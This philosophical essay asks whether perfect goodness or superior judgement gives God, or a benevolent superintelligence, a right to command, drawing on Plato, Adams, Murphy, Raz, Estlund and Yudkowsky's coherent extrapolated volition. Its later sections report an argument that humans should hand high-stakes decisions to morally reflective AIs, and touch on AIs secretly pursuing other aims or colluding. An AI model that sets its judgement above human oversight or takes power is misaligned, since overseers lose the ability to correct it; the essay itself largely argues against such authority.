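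John Stuart Mill attacked a different way of protecting God from human moral judgement. Henry Mansel, an Anglican theologian, had applied the philosopher William Hamilton's views about the limits of human knowledge to religion. He held that we cannot know what an infinite being's attributes are in themselves, so we cannot assume that God's goodness is human goodness on a larger scale. In his *Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), Mill replied that he would not call any being good unless it was good in the sense he meant when he called people good. If such a being could send him to hell for refusing, he wrote, "to hell I will go".

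Mill accepted that this being might have any amount of power over him, but denied that it could make him worship it. When people call God good, they expect him, for example, to keep his promises and not to torment the innocent. If God's goodness is a quality we can't know, we have no grounds for expecting any of this, and no more reason to trust him than to trust any other powerful stranger.

Mansel replied to Mill in *The Philosophy of the Conditioned*. Many theologians take a middle position, that we call God good by analogy, using "good" in an extended sense related to the ordinary one. Moral Apologetics' *Response to Chapter 15 of Russ Shafer-Landau's Book* uses this position to answer Shafer-Landau's objection that if "good" means "favoured by God", then "God is good" means only that God favours himself.

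How well this answers Mill depends on how close the two senses are. A small child can't see why a good father would make her swallow bitter medicine, but she can see that he feeds her and comes when she cries. If we can recognize some of God's goodness in the same way, we can still rely on it. If nothing God could do would count against his being good, calling him good gives us no reason to trust him.

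### An AI in God's place

In his 2026 essay for The Hastings Center, Kaebnick asks Plato's question of AI instead of God. Would things be good because AI chose them, or would AI choose them because they were good? He concludes that the dilemma has no force for AI. Many believers would call Plato's question a false choice because they can't separate God from goodness, but AI and goodness are plainly separate. Nothing would become good just because an AI chose it, and we can easily imagine an AI choosing something terrible, such as subjugating or destroying humanity.

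Kaebnick concludes that we should pursue the good whether or not AI is a god, and agrees with the pope that this requires adequate regulation. The hope at A.G.I. House that AI will be wonderful reminds him of the view that whatever AI chooses is good, and he warns that blindly accepting AI's choices is dangerous.

Kaebnick is right that AI and goodness are separate, but this looks more like an answer to the dilemma than a reason to set it aside. On his view, good things are good whatever the AI chooses. Many theists find this answer hard to accept about God, because it seems to put something above him. Nobody needs an AI to be the source of morality, so the answer doesn't raise the same difficulty for AI.

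He also asks why we should assume that an AI would choose the good at all. A benevolent superintelligence does so by definition, since it reliably aims at what is good for people. But we still need to know what "good" means in that definition.

#### If right is whatever the AI says

Suppose the AI's approval is what makes an act right. Then every superintelligence counts as good, including one that approves of killing everyone. A company couldn't find out whether its AI was good by asking it, because any AI that approved of itself would pass.

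The first problem Socrates raised for Euthyphro, that the gods disagree, would also apply to superintelligences if their judgments made acts right or wrong. Suppose two companies each build a superintelligence, and in a drought one system approves of rationing water while the other condemns it. Rationing would then be both right and wrong.

#### If right is independent of the AI

Suppose instead that acts are right or wrong whatever the AI says. The AI's word is then evidence of what is right, as a river gauge's reading is evidence of a flood. In principle we could check it against other evidence, and replace the AI if we found something more reliable.

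An AI's moral advice could be hard to check. A town can check an overnight flood forecast by morning, but if the AI says the town should spend its money on a school rather than a nursing home, no event the next day will show whether it was right. People would have to test the AI on moral cases where they are already confident and consider whether its arguments make sense to them. So they would need some grasp of right and wrong before they had grounds to trust it.

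#### If the AI's nature is the standard

An AI gets its character from training, in which developers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a network so that its outputs do better on examples and ratings. The developers have some idea of what they want before the AI has any character. This is an objection to extending Alston's theory to AI by saying that the AI's character is itself the standard of goodness.

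The real metre bar has a similar history. Koons points out that the metre was already defined and the bar's makers tried to match that definition, so he has to imagine a different history before the bar can play the role Alston gives it. A trained AI is like the real bar. If it turned out to be cruel, its developers would say the training had failed, judging it by the standard they had tried to make it meet. A different training run might also have given it a different character, whereas theists who take Alston's view usually think God's character could not have been different.

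A superintelligence might outgrow its training and arrive at better values than its developers had. But to call its new values better, we need a standard other than those values. If its character at each moment were the standard, any change in its character would count as an improvement, and so would reversing that change.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Perhaps the standard could come from people instead. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

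The proposal extends this idea to everyone and to harder questions. An AI would work out what people would want if four things were true of them:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose that Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and wants to grow out of it. The AI would not count the murder as something Fred wants.
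- They had grown up further together, since nobody's views develop in a padded cell.

The AI would then look for where people's volitions agree, or "cohere". Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should fail visibly and safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace. He also warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

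Plato's question applies to this proposal too. Would an act be right because idealised humanity would want it, or would idealised humanity want it because it is right?

#### If our idealised wishes make things right

Yudkowsky himself raises the hardest case for this answer. Suppose only 20% of people are nice, or would be after extrapolation. The other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power use it however they like, even to create innocent conscious beings and torture them, because the rule wouldn't harm any of the people voting. If idealised wishes make things right, the torture would be right. The same problem arises if God's commands make things right and God commands the torture of a child.

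He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to write a ban into the starting design, because a programmer who did that would be imposing his own morality on everyone. He thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

A defender could reply that our idealised selves would never want such a thing, much as theists reply that God would never command it. Whether they would depends on what we are like now. If a sadist knew more and thought faster, he would probably be a more effective sadist. Making him more the person he wishes he were won't change his values if he has no wish to be kinder. Growing up further with other people might change them, and Yudkowsky included that condition partly to capture the social forces that make people nicer. But he allows that most people might not turn out nice.

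Yudkowsky doesn't tell the AI to find the wisest people and follow them, because it would have to get its definition of wisdom from us. He writes that the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self". Our nature has the role here that God's nature has in Alston's theory, but Alston could assume that God's nature is perfect, and nobody assumes that about ours.

#### If our idealised wishes track what is right

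If acts are right or wrong whatever anyone wants, then our idealised wishes are evidence of which acts are right, and the question is how good that evidence is. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to think it is good. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes and would disappear if people knew more. And if some moral argument would convince anyone who listened with an open mind, extrapolated humanity would accept it.

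He also points out that an AI can find the idea of an inalienable right only in the minds of people who believe in one, because it isn't recorded anywhere else. But this is about how the AI could learn of a right, so someone who thinks that torture would be wrong even if everybody wanted it can agree with him.

Samantha Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's readers, asked why the AI should consult everyone when a few people might have a better vision. Yudkowsky answered that if programmers chose the wise people, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are careful enough to fear making a mistake. He would tell them not to trust their present convictions and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. He thinks they would give him the same advice, so he follows it himself.

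This is a good argument against programmers imposing their own morality, however one answers Plato's question. It shows that consulting everyone is fair and cautious, but a fair procedure can still give a wrong result. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he says he would decline to help with some things even if humanity's idealised wishes favoured them. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would review the predicted outcome before the AI was irrevocably set in motion and could only approve or reject it. A judge who rejects an outcome that humanity's idealised wishes support must be using some other standard.

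Elsewhere in the paper he sounds closer to the opposite view. He says that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more and had grown further, and "call it the right answer". He never quite makes clear which view he holds.

He is clearer about authority. He thinks the system would have "no moral authority", and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with it. It would still be enormously powerful, and he accepts that it might affect people without their consent. But he contrasts it with imaginary gods, who give orders and demand allegiance, and says we need a system that will "shut up and help". If the system told Fred that a better-informed Fred would choose box B, Fred would learn something about where the diamond is. If Fred took box A anyway, he would be disappointed, but he wouldn't have disobeyed anyone.

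## Does perfect goodness give a right to command?

Yudkowsky wanted his AI to act for people's good but thought nobody would have a duty to obey it. Many theists take the opposite view of God. They think perfect goodness is enough to give a being a right to command. The best arguments for this view are attempts to explain what such a being's command adds to the good reasons we already have.

### Authority as part of being perfect

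The shortest argument is that authority is a perfection. A perfect being has every quality that it is better to have than to lack. A being whose commands bind everyone seems greater than one whose commands people may ignore, just as a being who knows everything seems greater than one who makes mistakes. So a perfect being has authority for the same reason it has knowledge, which is that it is perfect.

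David Baggett and Jerry Walls, who defend divine command theory, argue from all of God's perfections together. Hadsell quotes them as saying there are "no good grounds for doubting his authority". When people reject a ruler, they usually point to his ignorance, selfishness or cruelty. God has none of these faults, so Baggett and Walls conclude that nobody can reasonably refuse him and that we ought to accept him as an authority.

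Another argument starts from what a good being would order. If God commanded something we had no good reason to do, he would be asking us to act unreasonably, and a perfectly good being wouldn't do that. So we have good reason to do whatever he commands. The argument is most persuasive when the command concerns something previously optional. Suppose people need a weekly day of rest, any day would do, and God tells them to rest on the seventh. Before the command they had no reason to prefer the seventh day to the sixth, but now they have a decisive one, which the command seems to have created.

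### Adams on what obligations are

In *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, Robert Adams (1987) bases his argument on the proposal that having an obligation consists in another person or a group requiring something of us, in certain ways and under certain conditions. He thinks this explains two things that other theories explain badly.

Obligations can motivate us even when we don't expect any good to come of meeting them, as when someone keeps a promise that no longer benefits anyone. Adams thinks that people comply because they value their relationship with whoever is making the demand. A visitor who follows a foreign country's customs because he remembers that he is a guest is expressing respect for the relationship he already has with his hosts, not trying to get anything out of them.

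Adams also considers guilt. Suppose a man offends a friend and the two stop speaking. If he later learns that the estrangement did his friend good, his guilt may ease, but it won't go away unless his friend forgives him. Adams concludes that guilt consists largely in being alienated from someone who required something of us. A person who breaks her own principle without giving anyone cause to be angry with her has reason to feel ashamed of herself but not guilty.

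Human demands can't be the whole of morality, however. Adolf Eichmann's superiors required him to arrange the transport of Jews to extermination camps, so he had a duty in a sociologist's sense, but it had no moral force. Sometimes, too, no community demands enough of its members. Adams therefore proposes that moral obligations come from the demands of a loving and just God, who understands us and our circumstances completely and shares a history with believers. God's demands can reach people whose own society asks too little of them, and because he is a person, he can forgive those who fail to meet them. *Adams on the nature of obligation* (2009), a chapter on a later version of the theory, adds that bringing in a loving God keeps horrendous acts of cruelty from counting as duties.

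The argument that disobedience damages our relationship with a good commander is probably the strongest route from goodness to authority, because it explains what a command adds to the information it conveys. A household can learn from a gauge on a bridge that the river is rising, but it has no relationship with the gauge to damage by staying at home.

### Pruss on loving and obeying

Pruss (2007) derives a duty to obey God from a duty to love him. People often argue that we ought to love God, that anyone who loves God ought to obey him, and that we therefore ought to obey him. Pruss begins by accepting Murphy's criticism that this conclusion doesn't follow. A surgeon may have a duty to cut out a tumour, and if she cuts it out, she has a duty to stitch up the wound. But if she never operates, she has failed in only one duty, because there is no wound to stitch.

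Pruss says the argument does work when the second act is part of the first. Handing over the money is part of paying a debt, so a debtor has a duty to hand it over. If obeying God is part of loving him, the duty to love him includes a duty to obey.

Pruss takes from Aquinas the idea that people who love someone treat him as a second self and count his reasons as their own. Some of those reasons exist only because he has set himself a goal. Pruss imagines a friend who becomes a vegetarian. The friend doesn't think morality requires it, but he sees it as a good way to affirm the value of animal life. His decision gives him a new reason to avoid meat, and it gives anyone who loves him a reason to cook him a dish without it.

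God can set himself goals too. Pruss thinks that mercy and strict justice are both good, that neither is better, and that God chose to show human beings more mercy than strict justice. God may also make it his goal that a particular person do something. He knows all her plans and desires and gives them their due weight, so if he judges that his goal matters more than hers, he is right. If she loves God as much as she loves herself, she will put his goal first, so Pruss doesn't have to assume that she should love God more than herself.

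### Murphy's reply

Murphy accepts that a perfect being's commands would always deserve compliance and denies that this gives the being authority. His argument for the compliance thesis, in the second chapter of his book, turns on what it is to give an order sincerely. In outline it runs like this:

1. Anyone who sincerely commands a person to do something takes her to have decisive reason to do it. An officer who says "Leave the house, though you have no good reason to" has undercut his own order.
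2. God is always sincere.
3. God is never wrong about what people have decisive reason to do.
4. So whenever God commands someone to do something, she has decisive reason to do it.

The second step needs the most care. In Genesis, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac and stops him at the last moment. If God never thought that Abraham should kill Isaac, the order looks insincere. A defender could say that Abraham had decisive reason to set out for the mountain, and that God wanted nothing more from him. The same difficulty is more serious for a benevolent AI. An AI adviser that cared only about keeping people alive might order a family to leave by nine, knowing that the flood would arrive at midnight and that the family always takes three hours to pack. The order is kind, but the family doesn't have decisive reason to be out by nine. So even the compliance thesis requires the adviser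 to be honest as well as benevolent.

Even if the four steps succeed, they establish only that there is always decisive reason to comply, not that the command created that reason. The river gauge example illustrated this gap. For the authority thesis to be true, the command itself must help create the duty.

Moral goodness does not by itself give anyone a right to command. Goodness is a matter of what someone wants and how he acts, so it limits the commands he will give but doesn't make them binding. For example, a town may have a resident who is fair, patient and learned in the law, and who would never give an unjust verdict. Until somebody appoints her as a judge, her verdict on two neighbours' quarrel over a fence binds neither of them, however good it is.

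Believers might answer that God claims authority in scripture, and that a perfectly good being wouldn't claim something it didn't have. That may be a good reason to believe that God has authority, but it doesn't show that God's goodness is the source of that authority. An honest woman's word is a good reason to believe that she is a judge, even though her honesty didn't make her one.

The day of rest looks like a better answer to Murphy, since there the command did seem to create the reason, but the example assumes that God has authority over the people he is addressing. If he doesn't, telling them to rest on the seventh day gives them no decisive reason to prefer that day, unless it does so in some ordinary way, such as by getting all their neighbours to rest then too. If they have no such reason, the compliance thesis implies that God won't command it. A perfectly good being that lacked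 authority would keep to commands that people already had reason to follow. So God's restraint could explain why he never commands without good reason.

#### Is authority a perfection?

The argument that authority is itself a perfection would avoid all this, because it doesn't go through goodness. Hadsell, following Murphy, rejects it.

One difficulty is that authority is a relation to others. If God had never created anyone, he would have had nobody to command, but most theists think he would have been no less perfect. A defender can say that the perfection is a standing power, so that God would have authority over any rational beings there happened to be. But this works only if such a power is possible. Theists don't think it is a defect in God that he can't draw a square circle. Likewise, if nobody can have authority over another adult just by being excellent, it is no defect in God that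 he lacks such authority. The argument therefore assumes that excellence alone can give someone authority, which is what it needs to prove.

#### Having reason to submit

Baggett and Walls could fall back on the claim that we would be unreasonable not to accept God's rule. Hadsell thinks their argument shows only this, and that it isn't enough to establish authority. He gives the example of a personal trainer who would transform our lives if we did what he said. We would be foolish to turn him down, but if we do, he has no right to order us to do push-ups.

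Murphy makes a similar point with a baseball card collection. If a friend saved a man's life, gratitude might require him to give her the collection, but it isn't hers until he hands it over. She would have good reason to think badly of him if he kept it, but she would have no right to take it from his house.

Dodsworth (2011), in *Understanding Divine Authority*, quotes Murphy as saying that we "are not born under God's authority", though each of us is bound to submit to it. On this view, until we submit, God's commands do not by their nature oblige us, just as Dodsworth's orders would not oblige the President of the United States. Dodsworth doubts that Murphy has shown that everyone has decisive reason to submit, but he thinks that a Christian who loves God has such a reason.

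### How far Adams and Pruss escape the objection

Adams can reply that Murphy's question, what gives God the standing to create duties, is the wrong one to ask. Secular Frontier's *What Explains God's Moral Grounding Power?*, a blog post critical of divine command theory, argues that a theory like Adams's can't answer it by pointing to God's authority. If God's commands bind us because he has authority, then we already had an obligation to obey him that no command created. But on Adams's theory, every moral obligation just is a command of God's.

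Adams doesn't need to say that authority comes first, though. On his 1979 view, understanding the word "wrong" tells us only what role wrongness plays, and we then have to find out which property plays that role best. The usual comparison is with water. People knew water as the liquid in rivers and wells long before chemists discovered that it was H2O, and nobody then needed a further explanation of what entitles H2O to be water. If commands of a loving God best fit what we know about obligation, then those commands are our obligations, and there is no gap between the two for Murphy to point to.

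Murphy has a different objection to theories of this kind. Most philosophers think that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If one killing is wrong and another isn't, something else must distinguish them, such as self-defence. But if God is free to command different things, two worlds could apparently be alike in every non-moral respect while the people in them had different duties. The commands can't count as the non-moral difference, because on this theory being commanded and being obligatory are the same property. *Divine Command Theory and Moral Supervenience* replies that worlds with different divine commands always differ in some non-moral way. That seems likely, since a prophet would at least hear different words.

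A bigger problem is that goodness alone does not create obligations in Adams's theory, because God must actually make the demand. Some critics suggested that he could drop God and say that our obligations are whatever a loving God would command if there were one. Adams answers that a merely imagined demand does little to motivate people, and that there is no single set of commands that any loving God would give. He believes, for example, that a loving God could have laid down different principles about euthanasia. So on his theory, a perfectly good being that had never had anything to do with us would not put us under any obligation. God's goodness qualifies him to be the supreme demander, but we are bound because he has made demands within a relationship that we have reason to value.

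Adams also needs God to be loving, and Murphy has since argued that perfection doesn't guarantee this. In *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, a reply to a critic, Murphy restates his view that the ethics of an absolutely perfect being is not an ethics of maximal love. By ethics he means a being's dispositions to treat various things as reasons for acting. If Murphy is right, an argument from God's perfection would not by itself establish the loving God Adams needs.

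Pruss stays closer to goodness, since he thinks our duty to love God rests partly on how lovable God is. But he gives up the claim that God's commands create duties. He says God's will binds us, and a command is mainly evidence of that will. God still does more than the gauge, which reports a flood that would have come anyway, because the duty exists only if God wills the act. Adams disagrees that God's will alone is enough. He holds that an unexpressed wish is not a command and creates no obligation.

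It is also unclear whether Pruss is describing obedience. A host who serves beef to his vegetarian friend has been inconsiderate, but he hasn't disobeyed anyone. Pruss would reply that other reasons can outweigh the friend's wishes, while God's wishes can be strong enough to exclude all other reasons. This reply probably gives people who accept the duty to love God a duty to do his will. But the argument depends on God's knowledge and dignity as well as his goodness, and Pruss admits that his account is "a mere sketch".

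On Pruss's view, lower angels owe obedience to higher ones, and human beings owe it to the lowest unfallen angel. He accepts this consequence, odd as it looks, because an angel has greater dignity than we have, so its goals weigh more. The same argument would apply to a superintelligence only if its goals really mattered to it and its greater intelligence gave it greater dignity. Most people deny that cleverer human beings have greater dignity than less clever ones. Even if both conditions held, the AI's wishes wouldn't always come first, since Pruss allows that a person's duties to her family could outweigh an angel's wishes.

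### Two good advisers

Suppose the town on the river has two advisers, equally wise and equally devoted to it. The town has 1,000 households and only enough buses and rescue crews to keep one road moving. One adviser orders everybody to leave by the north road, and at the same moment the other orders everybody to leave by the south road. If every household takes the same road, 900 get out, whichever road it is. If the households split between the roads, both roads jam and only 400 get out.

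Each adviser's order would save 900 households if everyone obeyed it, and no other plan would save more. If goodness were enough to give a right to command, both advisers would have that right, and every household would have a duty to go north and a duty to go south. Promises can also create conflicting duties, but only for someone who has made both promises, and the households have done nothing to take on either duty. If half the households conscientiously obeyed one adviser and half obeyed the other, the town would lose 600 households instead of 100.

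Each household needs to know which way everyone else is going. If someone tossed a coin in the town square and everyone followed the result, 900 households would be saved. The town might also have a flood warden who makes mistakes, and whose chosen road would save only 850 households, but whom everyone is used to following. The town would do better to follow the warden than to split between two perfect advisers.

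So something other than goodness has to settle which adviser to follow, and there are two obvious candidates. One is coordination. If most people have already set out north, everyone else has decisive reason to go north too. But they would have the same reason if a rumour had sent people north, so the north adviser doesn't gain any standing just because that order happened to catch on.

The other candidate is choice. If the town voted last spring to follow the north adviser in emergencies, that vote sets that adviser's order apart from the equally good order to go south. A household that goes south anyway is ignoring the town's arrangement, although anyone who voted against it may ask why it should bind them.

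If each of these two good advisers knew what the other was about to say, they would certainly settle on one road. But neither road is better, and their goodness favours neither adviser, so they would have to toss a coin or let one of them go first.

A theist can object that there is only one God, so nobody will ever have to choose between two perfect commanders. This is a fair reply to the problem of conflicting duties, but it doesn't explain why we have the duties we do. If, as Adams's remark about euthanasia implies, one loving God might have permitted what another would have forbidden, our duties can't follow from God's being loving. On Adams's view, they depend on what the God who created us has actually required of us.

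Someone could also say that authority belongs only to whoever is best. God would then have no rivals, but a superintelligence that ruled because it was the best available would lose its right to rule as soon as another company released a slightly better one, even if nobody had noticed yet that it was better.

### Should we hand over to a good AI?

Few people have argued in detail that good AIs should run things, but Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. By "morally reflective" he means AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their minds when they hear a good argument. The piece is a personal guest post on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, where he was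 a visiting scholar.

He expects such AIs to decide better than people for three reasons. Developers can aim for virtue when they build an AI, whereas human evolution had no such aim. AIs will also be cleverer, and they will be fast enough to keep up when technology is changing very quickly. He thinks nearly every past society committed terrible wrongs, often without noticing, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. He also thinks there is an enormous amount to lose. He guesses that a future governed by a sensible compromise between moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody steered would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the value of the best.

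His conditions are that, before humans hand over, they should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other aims. The AIs should be very intelligent and good at philosophy, have stable preferences, and be willing to revise their values. They should also have proved themselves on less important tasks, such as running a company. He is unsure anyone can meet the condition about philosophy. In a follow-up, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives odds of roughly 60% that people could even in principle build an AI that gets important moral questions right.

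If all the conditions hold, these are good reasons for humans to hand over power, but they don't show that anyone already owes the AIs obedience. He says that people who refused would be making a terrible mistake, but never that they would be disobeying anyone. A perfectly good AI that nobody had put in charge would be like the learned resident whom nobody has appointed as a judge.

His comparison with chess has the same limit. He points out that giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's strongest player, would not improve Carlsen's play. He is right, and this is a good argument against expecting human oversight to improve the decisions of a much wiser AI. But if the beginner is playing his own game and has asked Carlsen for help, he is still entitled to reject Carlsen's advice to move his queen. Carlsen has no right to move it for him, even though the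 beginner will probably lose.

#### Where he comes closer to claiming a right

In two places the essay comes closer to the view that AIs would have a right to rule. One is its proposal to give political rights to digital minds, meaning AIs that are conscious and whose lives can go well or badly. He expects them to become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. But these are the rights of voters, so no single AI would gain the right to give orders. They also don't depend on goodness, since a foolish or selfish digital mind would have the same claim to a vote as a wise one. If a mostly digital electorate had authority over the human minority, that authority would have the same basis as any other majority's.

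The other place is his reply to the worry that handing power to an AI would disenfranchise people. He finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of the decisions it produces. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which cancer treatments scientists develop, and few people object to denying children the vote. If he is right, rule by a wise AI might not wrong anyone. In the terms Christiano and Sciaraffa use for governments, this would support giving the AI a liberty to rule, but showing that people had a duty to obey would take a further argument.

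Other parts of his proposal suggest that he isn't claiming such a duty. He offers a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. If the handover happens early, he also wants a legal way for people to take back control, like a constitutional convention. If an AI's goodness gave it a right to rule, people who took power back from a good AI would violate that right. He worries that they might make worse decisions, but he doesn't suggest that they would wrong the AI.

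Readers of the newsletter mostly pressed him on other points. One commenter on Forethought's site argued that however virtuous AIs were, whoever held "the keys to their minds" could rewrite them and so capture every institution at once. He replied that he supports handovers only when the AIs are smart, reflective and virtuous. This keeps his argument consistent, but it means that a household taking orders from the AI would need to know that it was still good, not just that it had been good at the handover.

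#### When good AIs disagree

He suggests that governments could hand over power only if several leading AIs agree on a plan, to prevent a company or government from building an AI that serves its own interests. He imagines Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each building an AI that is supposed to be moral, with investigators checking that the AIs aren't colluding. This is a sensible safeguard, since three systems with different biases are unlikely to agree on a plan that favours one company.

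It works less well for choices like the one between the north and south roads. Three equally good AIs could each recommend a different plan without any of them being wrong, and if governments waited for agreement, the roads might flood first. The compromise Bentham's Bulldog discusses is between moral theories. If there turn out to be no moral facts, he wants an AI to decide as if it were a parliament in which each theory had seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. The seats would depend on what people would think, not on how good the AI is.

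He and his host on Forethought's podcast also discuss electing AIs to office, using "President Claude" as an example. Two wise and honest AIs might run in such an election with different plans for the same budget. Only the winner would have a president's authority, even though the loser was just as good.

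## Does superior judgement give a right to command?

The two candidates in that election were equally wise. Suppose instead that one had been far wiser than the other and all the voters. Plato and Aristotle both asked whether a large enough gap in wisdom would settle who should rule, and both used gods to illustrate it.

### Divine herdsmen and godlike men

In the *Statesman*, Plato has a visitor from Elea define the king as a herdsman of human beings, and then tell a myth that exposes a mistake in the definition. In the myth, God tended human beings during the age of Cronus as people now tend the lower animals. Nobody needed states or farms, because food grew by itself. Demigods herded the various species so well that there was no war or quarrel among them. Then God let go of the world, and human beings had to look after themselves.

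The visitor concludes that his definition described a god. Statesmen today resemble their subjects in nature and upbringing, so none can claim a shepherd's standing. He also doesn't assume that the herded people were happier. He thinks they were if they spent their leisure on philosophy, but hints that they weren't if they only ate, drank and gossiped. Yudkowsky makes much the same complaint about the humans in Banks's Culture.

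In the *Laws*, Plato gives a moral reason why no human being should rule people as a herdsman rules a herd. Cronus knew that no human could have total, unaccountable power without becoming proud and unjust. So he put cities under daemons, a race nobler than ours, just as farmers don't put oxen in charge of oxen. Now that the daemons no longer rule, Plato wants law to rule instead, with magistrates as its servants.

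A benevolent superintelligence resembles one of these daemons. It has better judgement than we do, and by assumption power doesn't corrupt it, so Plato's reason for distrusting human rulers wouldn't apply to it. But the comparison with cattle can't explain authority, since an ox has no duty to obey the farmer.

Aristotle's version of the argument is about citizens, who can have duties. In Book III of the *Politics* he argues that offices should go to people with the qualities the work needs, just as the best flutes should go to the best players rather than the best-born. He then imagines someone so superior in virtue and political ability that no one else compares, like a god among men. Making laws for him would be as absurd as hares demanding equality from lions. Some cities banish people who stand out too much, but Aristotle thinks nobody would say that a city should banish a man for outstanding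 virtue. Nor could it make him a subject, since that would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. Aristotle concludes that everyone should obey him gladly, and in chapter 17 he adds that this rule should be permanent.

In Book VII of the *Politics*, Aristotle imagines rulers who surpass their subjects in body and mind as much as gods and heroes surpass men. He argues that if this superiority were also obvious to the subjects, it would be better for the same people always to rule. He thinks nobody is that superior, so citizens should take turns ruling.

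Aristotle's argument gives a city a strong reason to put the godlike man in charge. It may even show that passing him over is unjust, as it would be to give the best flute to a worse player. But he has no right to command until the city chooses him, just as a learned resident has no right to decide cases until someone appoints him as a judge.

### Raz's service conception

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), defends the best-known modern account on which better judgement can make someone an authority. He calls it the service conception, because an authority has to serve the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its main requirements:

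- The normal justification thesis: the person is likely to comply better with reasons that already apply to her if she accepts the directives as binding and tries to follow them than if she tries to follow those reasons directly.
- The independence condition: on the matter in question, it is better for her to act on the right reasons than to decide for herself without the authority's help.
- The dependence thesis: the authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.

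A binding directive also replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to weigh. Raz compares this to a court case, where the two sides can't reopen the dispute once the judge has ruled.

In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. One member wants the club to run well but doesn't care about the toys. Following the board's rules will serve her aims better than working out her own, and deciding this matter for herself is worth little to her. So the ban binds her, and she should stop weighing the arguments for and against toys.

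Among human beings, the normal justification thesis limits authority to some people and some matters, because nobody knows best about everything. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz says that an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on the safety of drugs. A villager who has lived by a river all his life may likewise not be under its authority on the river's navigation and conservation. Suppose the villager is right about the river 95 times out of 100 and the government's engineers are right 90 times. If he obeyed the engineers, he would make twice as many mistakes.

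#### An adviser who is never wrong

These exemptions disappear if the adviser is omniscient and honest and wants only what is good for us. The villager does better by obeying it in the five cases he would have got wrong, and no worse in the other 95. The pharmacologist, and everyone else who ever makes mistakes, would also do better by obeying it. God would also meet the normal justification thesis for every human being on every subject. So on Raz's theory, whether God or such an adviser has authority over us depends almost entirely on the independence condition, which says that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding well.

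Kirby explains that the proviso protects autonomy. For Raz, autonomous people partly create what is valuable in their lives by taking up projects, commitments and relationships. If the flood adviser tells a woman to leave her house tonight, getting out matters far more than deciding unaided. But an order about which of two men to marry could defeat its own purpose, because part of what makes a marriage valuable is that the couple chose each other.

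However, an omniscient adviser would know how much it is worth to her to make each decision herself, including what she would learn from getting it wrong. If it cared about her good, it would give orders only where the proviso allowed them, and would otherwise give advice or say nothing. Every order it gave would then pass Raz's test. Murphy reaches a similar result about God's commands but denies that this gives God authority, whereas Raz's theory seems to imply that it does.

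The proviso still restricts the adviser in two ways. The first concerns the number of orders. A person may make forty small decisions a day, such as what to eat and which road to take, and making any one of them herself matters little to her. If the adviser took over all forty, she might lose something important even though each order would satisfy the proviso on its own. A defender of Raz can reply that we should apply the proviso to whole areas of life as well as to single decisions. This seems right, but it means that even an adviser with unlimited knowledge would have authority over much less than everything.

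The other restriction is that we may have no way to compare the value of acting rightly with the value of deciding for ourselves. Critics raise this as an objection, and Raz accepts that it often happens. Placani quotes his conclusion that "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined". An omniscient adviser couldn't settle such cases, because there is no fact for it to know.

#### Authority that people can recognise

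Raz also holds that people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Otherwise, he says, anyone who obeyed the right authority would have done so by luck. Aristotle similarly requires that the rulers' superiority be obvious to their subjects. If Raz's requirement applies to God, a person who inquires honestly and still can't find out whether God exists isn't under God's authority, a conclusion many believers would reject.

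Kirby asks whether people must believe that the conditions are met, and finds support in Raz's work for both answers. If they must, a townsman who refuses to believe that the adviser is infallible isn't bound to obey it, however many floods it has predicted. If they need not, the adviser could have authority over him. But Raz would then lose his reassurance that people under authority still act on their own judgement, which depends on their using that judgement to recognise the authority.

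### Who made you boss?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that a few people know better than the rest which these are, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. Even if an expert is right, others can still ask who made him boss. Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) makes a similar objection about AI. It traces the assumption that whoever sees more governs better from Plato's philosopher-kings to central planning, and argues that being better at detecting errors doesn't entitle an AI to choose which errors to correct.

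Raz's defenders can answer Estlund's question by pointing out that people can have authority without being appointed. Parents, for example, have authority over their small children although nobody appointed them. Similarly, if the household can best do what it already ought to do by obeying the adviser, then perhaps nobody needs to put the adviser in charge.

Estlund also argues that political power is legitimate only if its justification could be accepted from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will always disagree about who the experts are. This is a powerful argument against letting professors run a country, but it is weaker against the flood adviser, because the whole town knows that the adviser never makes mistakes. It would regain much of its strength against a real AI if people reasonably disagreed about whether the AI was wise or benevolent.

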